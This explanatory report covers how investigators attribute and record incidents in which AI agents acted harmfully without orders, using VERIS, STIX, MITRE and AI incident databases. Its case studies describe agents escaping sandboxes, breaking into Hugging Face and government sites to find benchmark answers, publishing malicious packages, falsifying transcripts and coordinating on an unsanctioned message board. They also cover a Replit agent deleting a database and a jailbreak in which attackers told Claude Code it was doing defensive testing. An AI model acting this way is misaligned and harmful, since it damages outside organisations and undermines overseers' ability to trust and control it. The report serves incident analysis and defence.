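A developer investigating its own model has a stake in the result. The July finding suited Anthropic, because a misconfigured network is easier to fix than a model's dispositions. The September finding suited it less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, had already raised the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incident disclosures. The company also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the most worrying run.

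Anthropic's reassurances deserve more caution. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But in its own simulated tests of ordinary software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in 59 percent of runs, though the tasks could not be finished any other way. Anthropic concluded that such behaviour is not unique to security exercises. Mythos 5.1 never tried, which is encouraging. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's own study. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being tested.

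The obvious remedy is an outside investigator. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to conduct such investigations, or at least review them in depth, and to ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR would get transcripts from beyond the incident period and could talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information.

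METR's *Updates* page listed no report on these incidents as of 23 November 2026. Until one appears, a record that relies on Anthropic's explanation of its models' behaviour should state that the explanation is the developer's own.

Readers of an outside review need to know what the reviewers saw, what they could publish, and who had the power to stop them, as two other METR reviews show. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. They disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, and that it made no redactions. METR later received much greater access, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that this arrangement raised questions about independence. With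 that access, METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Correcting a published attribution

Other people have usually copied an investigator's first account by the time the investigator revises it. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page lists the PyPI case as Incident 1628, under a title stating that the model "reportedly published" a malicious package that compromised a real company. That title describes what the agent did, so it needed no correction in September, whereas a title about what the agent believed, such as "AI mistakes real company for simulation", would have.

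Anthropic handled the correction reasonably well. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that an in-depth analysis was under way, which warned readers that the July account was not final. In the September assessment, Anthropic repeated the earlier claim, explained why it no longer stood by that claim, and described the new evidence. The next day it corrected two errors in the assessment. PyPI had removed the package in under an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

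A writer can correct a factual error by replacing the old figure and adding a dated note. Withdrawing a claim about belief takes more care, because the agent's words are still in the log and only their interpretation has changed. The writer should keep the original sentence visible, mark it as withdrawn and give the reason. For the PyPI case, the note might read: "On 30 July we stated in this record that the agent believed its target was simulated. We withdrew that claim on 9 September because, although the agent repeatedly wrote that the target was simulated, stronger signs of a real system did not change its behaviour in later tests." The writer should add the note to the original page and any later report, and send it to every database, regulator and affected party that received the first version.

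### Which tests to run, and how to state the result

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes a mistake, where a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly violates the user's intent. The essay recommends writing down what each explanation predicts before testing it. In one example, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a program full of existing errors, and in 13 percent of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing them. If the model was avoiding work, it should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it also knew that the developer would disapprove, it might choose a narrow review that would miss the bypass, but it never chose one. The investigators concluded that the model was avoiding work but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and warned that their test for a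 cover-up could have missed it.

A practical order puts the cheap tests first and keeps the agent's own explanation from colouring everything else:

1. Save the full log and a snapshot of the files, and confirm that the same model version is still available.
2. Read the actions and tool results without the reasoning, and note what they suggest.
3. Read the reasoning. List each belief the agent stated, where it first appeared, and at least one innocent and one less innocent explanation.
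4. Show fresh copies the key evidence piece by piece.
5. Ask copies about the situation at several points in the log, with open, pointed and differently framed questions.
6. Resample just before the harmful step, with the log unchanged, with a neutral edit, and with evidence for and against the stated belief. Test permission separately from reality, then change both together, because either may be enough for the agent to continue.
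7. Ask the developer to examine activations, if the question is important enough.
8. Run the whole situation again from the start if the record will make a claim about the model in general.

An operator can often do the first six steps without the developer's help if it has the agent's full reasoning and can still call the same model. If the model has been withdrawn, or the log contains only a summary of the reasoning, the record should include what the agent wrote but no conclusion about what it believed.

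A report that gives a rate should also state how many copies were run, from which action, for how many turns, with what edit, and who or what graded the result. Copies restarted from the same point give closely related answers, so each extra copy adds less information than it seems to, and it is better to use several restart points.

For the confidence itself, "high" should mean that the trace, the answers and the resampling agree. "Moderate" fits when they mostly agree but another explanation remains plausible, and "low" when only the trace supports the claim or the tests conflict. On that scale, the three incidents that Anthropic tested in depth could produce these entries:

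| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real | It wrote so during the run and in 89% of later answers, and further proof changed nothing | High |
| Opus 4.7 continued because it took the company to be part of the exercise | A banner forbidding access cut continuation from 69% to 23%, but its answers about permission changed under questioning | Moderate |
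| The research model's belief in a replica helped to keep the attack going | Inserted statements that the target was real stopped every copy, but such statements are artificial | Moderate |
| Mythos 5 would have continued despite stronger, but not conclusive, signs of a real system | Resampling from two points, both before it published the package | Moderate |
| Mythos 5 sincerely believed that it was in a simulation | It wrote so throughout, but its answers contradicted each other and most of the evidence pointed the other way | Low |

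## Entering an agent's action in cybersecurity forms and threat-intelligence feeds

Most forms that a security team completes have separate lists for the actor, the action and the motive, and the team picks the nearest value from each. It can seldom enter a judgement such as "moderate confidence that the agent was looking for test answers". Other people then count the chosen values or load them into their own defences, often without reading the notes. VERIS, a vocabulary for counting incidents, and STIX, a format for passing warnings between organisations, both lack an obvious place for an agent that nobody told to attack.

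### VERIS, the vocabulary behind many breach statistics

The US telecoms company Verizon bases its yearly breach report on the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). In VERIS, the threat actor is whoever is behind the event, whether or not they mean any harm. Verizon's examples include a criminal who sends phishing emails and an employee who leaves sensitive papers in an aeroplane seat pocket. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) divides actors into external, internal and partner, and allows several in one incident. An actor doesn't have to be a person, since according to Open Risk Manual's *Threat Actor* the external category also covers "Mother Nature" and random chance.

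In VERIS, every incident has an actor, an action, an affected asset and an affected attribute, such as confidentiality, so the actor field can't be left empty. If the team doesn't know what kind of actor was involved, it records an actor of unknown kind.

VERIS records motive for each actor, so two actors in one incident can have different motives. Its *Actor Variables* (2014) describes the field's purpose as understanding "intelligent threat actors". The values include espionage, financial gain, ideology, grudge and convenience, with "Not Applicable" for unintentional actions.

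VERIS's *Threat Actions* requires at least one action per incident and sorts actions into seven categories. Agents have already taken actions that fit most of these categories.

| Action | Meaning | A possible entry for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Malicious code that runs on a device without the owner's informed consent | Mythos 5 published a malicious software package |
| Hacking | Intentional access or harm without authorisation, or beyond it | Opus 4.7 broke into a real company |
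| Social | Deceiving, manipulating or intimidating people | Mythos 5 used false identities on a software maintainer |
| Misuse | Using granted access in an unapproved way | Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze |
| Error | Doing something wrongly or inadvertently, or failing to do it | The same deletion, if the agent no longer had the instruction in its input |
| Physical | Acts that require being there, such as theft | – |
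| Environmental | Natural hazards and similar events | – |

The Replit deletion appears twice because the right category depends on something the public record doesn't contain. Missing laptops pose the same problem in VERIS. Its *Topic Specific Guidance* classes a lost laptop as an error by an internal actor and a stolen one as a physical action by an external actor, probably for money. If nobody knows how the laptop disappeared, the team's guess determines which actor, action and motive are recorded.

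VERIS's coding rules leave out an actor whose only part in an incident was a contributory error. If an employee accidentally misconfigures an application and somebody else breaks into it, only the intruder counts as a threat actor. Entering an agent as the intruder would therefore leave the people who set it up out of the actor field, if all they did was make a mistake.

These definitions date from version 1.3 of VERIS, from 2014. The lists of permitted values are in a separate file, which can change more often than the structure. A team should therefore check that file for agent values before using the closest older value.

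### STIX, a format for sharing warnings

Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) serves a different purpose. Organisations use it to send each other descriptions of attacks that software can read and act on. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), from the standards body that maintains the format, describes a graph in which objects are the nodes and relationships connect them. Five kinds of object are most likely to come up when an agent has done something harmful:

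- A threat actor has fields for goals, roles, resources, primary and secondary motivation, and sophistication, on a scale from "none" to "strategic".
- An identity describes a person, group, organisation or system. It can stand for a victim or a source of information as well as an attacker.
- A tool is legitimate software that a threat actor can use in an attack.
- Malware is malicious code.
- A campaign groups malicious activity over a period against particular targets, and can have an objective.

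OASIS's *Identifying a Threat Actor Profile* puts goals and motivations in the threat-actor object, and basic information such as contact details in the identity object. This leaves no obvious place to record an agent's aim. The STIX standard, as quoted on the programming documentation site pkg.go.dev, defines threat actors as "actual individuals, groups, or organizations believed to be operating with malicious intent". An agent is none of these, and a company whose agent went wrong may have had no malicious intent.

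The value lists are broader than the definition. The motivations include "accidental", for an actor who causes damage without meaning to, and the types include an accidental insider. The role "agent" means someone who carries out attacks, perhaps on another's behalf. A program that searches a feed for that word will therefore find human spies and criminals rather than AI agents.

The 2025 version of STIX lists 19 objects for describing threats, and none is for AI agents. OASIS did add "private-sector" to the types of threat actor, but using it for a company whose agent broke into another would still imply malice, because the threat-actor object does. Anyone who wants a field for agents can add one through an extension, for which OASIS requires a published definition. OASIS warns that future releases may not support the older way of adding custom fields.

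### What MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS add

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two catalogues of attack methods, which analysts use alongside these formats. ATT&CK records how real attackers behave, from first entry to the theft of data, and lists the groups and software involved. ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems.

ATT&CK works well for describing an agent's steps, since an exposed password gives the same access to whoever uses it. It is less useful for describing the actor. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, maps VERIS actors to ATT&CK groups, so an agent with no group behind it has nothing to map to. The Center also leaves VERIS's error category unmapped because ATT&CK doesn't cover unintentional errors. ATT&CK does have an entry for AI, but it describes AI as a capability that an attacker obtains.

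MITRE's ATLAS has added techniques specific to agents, such as poisoning the material an agent works from. These help when an outsider has manipulated the agent, but not when there was no adversary. MITRE also runs a portal where organisations can share AI incidents in confidence, but Pustozerova and colleagues observe that it covers AI systems in general and does not address what is specific to agents.

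### The Hugging Face intrusion, from both sides

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It announced in its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026 that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The system had uploaded a malicious dataset, run code on the servers that processed it, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the events from more than 17,000 log entries. It did not know which model the system used and considered two possibilities, a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open model that had none. The company reported the intrusion to the police.

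Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their refusals reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models write working attacks on known software flaws. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents started using a flaw in an internal service for software packages to reach the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, found exposed passwords belonging to its users, and compromised parts of its infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI calls the actions "unintended" and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

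Linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face took evidence from both companies. On 20 July, while following up an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also come across the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. Any one of these matches could have had another explanation, but together they made a coincidence very unlikely.

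The operator's account also contains facts that no victim could have known. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. It took the service offline, made some repairs, and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July, a day before the agents found another way out.

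### The two VERIS entries

VERIS entries describe an incident from the victim's point of view. When an incident has two victims, Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* recommends separate, linked entries. That suits this case, because the agents compromised both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's infrastructure.

| Field | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, after 21 July | OpenAI |
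|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | External, kind unknown | External, agents that OpenAI was running | Internal, agents on its own research systems |
| Motive | Unknown | Other: to get test answers | Other: to get test answers |
| Action | Hacking, malware | Hacking, malware | Misuse, hacking, malware |
| What they reached | Servers, credentials, internal datasets | The same, including customers' test solutions | The package service and research servers |

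"External" describes the break-in better than "partner". OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but the agents got in with other people's exposed passwords and newly discovered flaws, not through any access OpenAI had as a customer.

"Internal" fits OpenAI's case less well, since the category normally means staff, but it is still informative because OpenAI had given the agents a place on its systems and a shared password. Using that password to turn the package service into a message board was misuse, since the agents exploited no flaw to do it, while their escape to the internet did exploit one and was therefore hacking.

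The staff who let the June run continue are missing from the OpenAI column because VERIS doesn't record them if the agents are the actor and the staff made at most a contributory error. Running the test without the usual safeguards doesn't fit the VERIS categories either. It wasn't an accident, because OpenAI did it on purpose, or misuse, because OpenAI had the authority to do it. Both facts will be lost unless they are entered in the notes.

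### What to enter as the motive

Since the actor field names the agents, the motive field should describe what they were trying to achieve. Many people would probably choose "Not Applicable" instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But "Not Applicable" means that the action was unintentional, which contradicts classifying it as hacking, because hacking is intentional by definition. The contradiction arises because the actor field then describes the agents, whose commands had a goal, while the motive field describes OpenAI, which did not intend the break-in.

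Both companies provide unusually good evidence on that point. According to Hugging Face's technical report, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer assets the intruder accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, in five datasets. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A criminal group looking for something to sell would be very unlikely to leave this pattern.

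Besides taking test answers, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and messaging platform. They could have done this in pursuit of the same goal, but only the reasoning traces can show whether that was the reason.

Outsiders have seen some of that material. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes the message board as unsanctioned. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found the answer. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.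 The two statements may refer to different copies of the record, and an entry that relies on the transcripts should mention both.

### The same case in STIX

On 16 July, Hugging Face could reasonably have created a threat-actor object of unknown type. Someone or something had stolen credentials and hidden its traffic, and malice was the most likely explanation. The company could have linked the actor to a campaign, to the control script, recorded as malware, and to indicators, which are patterns such as account names or addresses that other organisations can search for in their own logs.

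After 21 July, the threat actor and the campaign no longer fit, because both imply malice. A more accurate version has these parts:

- an incident object for the break-in
- an identity of the class "organization" for OpenAI
- an identity of the class "system" for the agents, with the two models named in the description
- the general relationship "related-to" between them, because the more specific "attributed-to" starts from a threat actor, an intrusion set or a campaign
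- a note stating that, by OpenAI's account, nobody ordered the intrusion

This is correct but not very practical. The incident object in STIX 2.1 contains little more than a name and a description, and many programs will ignore the note. Some may also not be designed for an identity that is a system. ServiceNow's *Threat Entities* (2026), the guide to one commercial product, describes identities as individuals, groups or organisations.

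The author can mark the old threat actor as revoked and publish the replacement, though some recipients' systems may never process the change.

### How each choice changes statistics and warnings

A breach statistic can change substantially even when attackers behave the same way. According to Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, internal actors accounted for 35 percent of breaches in the 2024 report, up from 20 percent the year before, partly because new contributors were submitting breaches that organisations had been legally required to disclose. Of the internal breaches, 73 percent fell into the pattern for miscellaneous errors. About 26 of every 100 breaches were therefore internal errors, and only about nine were internal breaches of other kinds. Someone who saw only the rise from 20 to 35 percent could have concluded that disloyal staff were becoming a much bigger problem.

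The way analysts code agents' actions could also change the reported share of external breaches. Suppose a dataset has 100 breaches, 65 external and 35 internal, and analysts add ten in which an agent acted without orders. If they code all ten as external, the external share rises to 75 out of 110, or 68 percent. If they code them as internal, it falls to 65 out of 110, or 59 percent. If they follow the advice to make two linked entries for each breach, both categories grow by ten, and the total overstates the number of events unless somebody accounts for the links.

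The warnings that other organisations receive also depend on these choices.

| Entry for the Hugging Face intrusion | What it would count as | What a defender would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| External, motive unknown, hacking | An attack by unidentified outsiders | Search for the intruder and expect a return |
| External, espionage, hacking | Possible state spying | Bring in the government and protect secrets |
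| OpenAI as actor, not applicable, error | A company's mistake | Very little, since the mistake was elsewhere |
| Agents as actor, other motive, hacking | An intrusion by a company's agents | Check for the same agents and protect test answers |

The third row is the most misleading for other hosting companies, because the methods would have worked just as well for a criminal. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing before it knew who had used them, and anyone with a similar system needed to do the same. A warning should therefore keep its description of the methods when the actor changes.

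The expected duration of the threat should change, though, because a spying group would try again, whereas OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym evaluations after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the workloads of the unreleased model's family, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. STIX indicators can carry an end date, and it would be sensible to set one for accounts that only these agents used.

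Secure Blink, a security company, covered the intrusion in its threat feed on 20 July, when the attacker was still unknown. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reclassified the event as an internal evaluation failure rather than a campaign by an outside threat actor. The new description was right about the origin, but a subscriber who filters for outside threats might not see it, even though the intrusion came from outside Hugging Face.

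### When people direct the campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. People chose the targets and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. According to Anthropic, the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

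The GTG-1002 campaign is fairly easy to code, even though the agent did most of the work. In VERIS, the actor is external and state-affiliated, the motive is espionage and the action is hacking. In STIX, GTG-1002 is a threat actor that uses Claude Code as a tool. Agents also did most of the work in the Hugging Face intrusion, but there OpenAI's agents found their own targets, while people chose GTG-1002's. An agent's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to what belongs in the actor field.

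Like the AISI counts, this figure depends on the unit. If an agent runs 5,000 commands and people make six decisions, the agent's share of the steps is 99.9 percent. Its share of the working time or of the stages of the attack could be much lower.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, such as addresses or file fingerprints. Without them, other organisations could not check whether the group had been in their systems, and outsiders could not test Anthropic's account. Anthropic may have published none partly because the group relied mostly on common, freely available tools, which leave few distinctive traces. Anthropic had also notified victims and the authorities. The criticism is still fair, because two companies solved the Hugging Face case by sharing a handful of specific details.

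Other investigators have recovered much better evidence. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who installed coding agents on a compromised machine and left behind more than 1,000 recorded sessions. The sessions contained the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning and tool use. With such prompts, investigators can tell whether a person gave the order. Related files detailed breaches of at least 14 companies.

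An attacker and an AI model can also share the work of choosing targets. According to the security company Gambit, quoted in Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, Claude wrote thousands of reports telling the attacker which internal systems to target next. The attacker is still the actor, having talked the model out of its initial refusals and then used its advice. The record should also include the model's role in suggesting targets, since this can help defenders anticipate how the next campaign might run.

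### Attribution without the agent's log

Most victims will never see an agent's log, and independent researchers usually won't either, but they can still learn a lot about its actions from public records. In September 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which examined public records from a service that opens web addresses and checks them for threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access, and it had recorded their requests.

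The records contained three attempts to hack public sources of information between late May and late June. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents were apparently working on tasks unrelated to security. They seem to have been looking up statistics and turned to hacking when ordinary requests failed.

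Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. They did not make the same direct link for the university. OpenAI later confirmed all three, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026).

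A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) followed up with *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, which examines Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt to get around its database filters. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag that began with "oai". Anyone could have typed those letters, so the tag alone is weak evidence of whose agents they were. But 99.6 percent of the tagged requests also had the combination of settings needed to answer one public benchmark question, about school counsellors and racial harassment in four states. This match is strong evidence that the agents were working on that question, and somewhat weaker evidence of whose agents they were.

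In the 40 seconds before the hacking attempt, the agents sent a series of odd values to the site. The researchers write that the purpose of these queries is unclear without the reasoning traces. An agent might have been testing for weaknesses, or just working out how the site numbered the states.

The archive captured 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for information on early twentieth-century divorces, 13 of which contained attacks. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. The actor field should therefore be "external, kind unknown", and the notes should mention the resemblance.

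An outside investigation can also miss the outcome. The researchers saw no successful break-in at the Australian institute but warned that their records were incomplete. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health website in June and reached non-public data (Holmes, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*). The two events probably overlap, so anyone who had recorded the attempt as a near miss, which VERIS allows, would have had to reopen the entry.

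When an agent contacts a site through a public web archive, the site's log records the archive's address. If the site's staff publish that address as an indicator in a threat feed, other organisations may block the archive while the agent moves to a different service.

### Should the agent be the actor or a tool?

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, people argued over whether its models had "gone rogue", and the argument directly affects these forms. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the real story is OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering. She thinks it suits the company to describe its models as having autonomy or intent that they lack. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the researcher Johannes Klingebiel similarly thinks the company blamed the model when it should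 have admitted to a botched experiment. An analysis in Lawfare notes that OpenAI's disclosure described extremely capable models, not negligence or a badly configured sandbox.

The VERIS rule on contributory errors supports this worry, perhaps more strongly than the people who raise it realise. Under that rule, naming the agent as the actor can remove the operator's staff from the actor field. Anyone counting actors would then count agents but miss the June decision to let the run continue.

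Entering OpenAI as the actor would avoid that. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wrote that the "attacker" was OpenAI. This usefully corrects readers who imagine an unknown criminal, but in a form without the quotation marks, it would suggest that OpenAI had decided to break into another company.

Entering the agent as a tool has much the same defect. A STIX tool is something a threat actor uses, so the entry implies that someone used the agent against Hugging Face, and apparently nobody did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that laboratories can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that this attack demonstrated both. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, calls it deeply misleading to deny that the models went rogue. They were still pursuing the score OpenAI had set for them, but attacking Hugging Face was their own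 way of getting it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means going far beyond what the company intended, but not if it means developing malicious goals.

Khlaaf is right that a record should not obscure the operator's role. The claim that the agents had no autonomy is harder to accept, at least in the sense that matters for a record. OpenAI chose the test and removed the safeguards, but there is no sign that anyone there selected Hugging Face as a target. The agents made that choice, and a form can record that they did.

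### Testing the two-field solution

An obvious compromise is one field for the executor (whoever or whatever carried out the action) and another for the responsible party. Both "AI" and "OpenAI" would appear, so nobody would have to choose between them. The cases in this section and the Replit deletion show how well this works. The last column is an addition to the compromise.

| Case | Executor | Responsible party | Did anyone order the act? |
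|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Mostly Claude Code | The group | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Agents based on two OpenAI models | OpenAI | No, by OpenAI's account |
| Replit deletion | Replit's coding agent | Unsettled between the user and Replit | No sign of it |
| US Department of Education | Probably AI agents | OpenAI, inferred from outside | Unknown |
| Library and Archives Canada | Probably AI agents | Unknown | Unknown |

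Two fields keep the operator on record, provided that the form rejects entries that name only the executor. But they give GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face intrusion the same structure, an AI executor with an organisation behind it, even though only one of the organisations ordered the attack. Those who object to "tool" want that difference recorded, which requires the last column.

In the Replit row, naming only the user or only Replit as the "responsible party" would be arbitrary. The term also sounds like a legal finding. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* expects operators to be liable, but liability is for a court to decide. It is safer to list who developed the model, who ran the agent, and who gave it access.

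Even three fields don't cover what the operator knew and when. In the OpenAI case, the alert of 27 June may be the most important fact for anyone judging the company, but it describes neither the executor nor an order. The case needs a separate line on supervision, as the AISI incident did.

The standard lists in VERIS and STIX don't have separate fields for this information, and proposals for new ones are still being worked out. Until then, the writer can put it at the start of the notes. For Hugging Face's entry, the notes could begin: "Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model carried out the intrusion. OpenAI was running them in a security test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusion. Its staff had investigated an earlier alert about the same kind of test on 27 June and let the run continue."

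## Coding who acted in AI incident databases

Security teams usually fill in VERIS or STIX records for incidents they have investigated themselves. The editors of public AI incident databases mostly work from news articles and published disclosures, and they rarely see a log. They also code who acted in different ways, so an action that an agent took without being told to can appear under a company's name in one database and as an AI's decision in another. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that such differences in structure and detail make the data hard to combine.

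### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no actor field. Its editors enter an alleged developer, an alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) puts products and models under implicated systems, so an agent belongs there too. Incident 1152 breaks this rule by listing Replit's agent among the developers and deployers. The mistake is easy to make because all four fields draw on the same list of names.

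The deployer can be anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system. This definition would cover both OpenAI in the Hugging Face intrusion and the group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Only the group ordered an attack, and readers have to learn that from the description.

Editors can add the class "AI agent systems" when the evidence shows that a system took several consequential steps using tools or delegated authority. A product's marketing or its access to tools is not enough. Atherton and McGregor want the description to name the authority the agent exercised, such as deleting files, but to leave out speculation about motives. This is sensible for editors who work from press reports.

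The rules for near misses also affect which agent events get recorded. If a permission check had blocked the Replit command, AIID would usually not count the event as a near harm, because a built-in safeguard would have worked as designed. AISI's worst run would probably qualify, since an outside developer and a maintainer stopped the malicious code.

### Two optional taxonomies for autonomy and causes

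Outside contributors have added their own labels to AIID. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, contributed a taxonomy of harms that includes the system's autonomy at the time of the incident. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page defines three levels:

- Level 1: the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight.
- Level 2: the system acts, but a person watches and can override it in real time.
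- Level 3: the system makes suggestions and a person chooses whether to follow them.

Level 1, despite its low number, is the most autonomous. AISI's agents are at this level because nobody was watching the runs. The Replit agent is harder to place because Lemkin was working with it, but it would be at level 2 only if he could see the commands and stop them in time. The level depends on supervision, so it would be the same if he had ordered the deletion.

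CSET also asks whether the event was a test by developers or researchers, and whether the conditions were controlled or operational. AISI planned a controlled test, but its agents made part of it operational by acting on the live internet. But CSET's team annotated nearly 300 incidents from June 2022 to June 2024, so it never coded the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers technical causes. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, an annotator marks each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable), attaches a supporting passage from a report, and can add a comment. "Goal" means the purpose of the system, such as face recognition, so the Replit agent's goal would be code generation, regardless of what the agent was trying to achieve when it deleted the database. Under causes, "Unsafe Exposure or Access" would be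 a reasonable "potential" label because an agent in development could reach live data.

Attaching evidence to each label is a good habit for any record of an agent's behaviour. The two grades are less suitable for claims about belief, because neither covers an explanation that is merely possible.

### The MIT axes: which entity, and whose intent?

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from existing taxonomies. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies each risk by entity, intent and timing. The entity that causes the risk is coded as human, AI or other. The intent is coded as intentional if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one, or other. The timing is coded as before deployment, after deployment or other.

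Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how a language model applied these axes to AIID's incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the resulting counts:

| Axis | Counts |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before 22, other 8 |

The model must have coded at least 127 incidents as both caused by an AI and intentional, because it coded 416 incidents as intentional but only 281 as caused by a human and eight as "other". These 127 are very unlikely to all involve agents pursuing harmful plans. The definition of "intentional" gives the example of an AI that someone programmed to deceive, where the intention is the programmer's. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake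 videos, where the intention is also normally a person's. The combination "AI, intentional" is therefore unsuitable for counting agents that chose to do harm.

When an agent does something nobody ordered, the coder will probably enter AI as the entity, but the intent depends on whose goal the coder considers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get test answers, so the break-in was an expected outcome of the agents' goal but an unexpected outcome of OpenAI's. If the entity is AI, using the agents' goal and entering "intentional" is more consistent. AIID labels the Replit deletion "Unintentional", but nobody can establish that without the log, so "Other", which covers unclear intent, would be more accurate.

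Timing can also be misleading. Under the page's definition, deployment begins when end users have the product, so the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion would count as "pre-deployment" even though it harmed an outside company.

Slattery and colleagues now define the "other" entity to include risks arising from interaction between people and AI. That fits many agent incidents, in which a person grants broad access and the agent then uses it badly. "Other" accounts for 21 percent of the risks they coded, but for only eight of AIID's 988 classified incidents. Using it more often would group these agent incidents with cases whose cause is unknown, and a search for AI actions would miss both.

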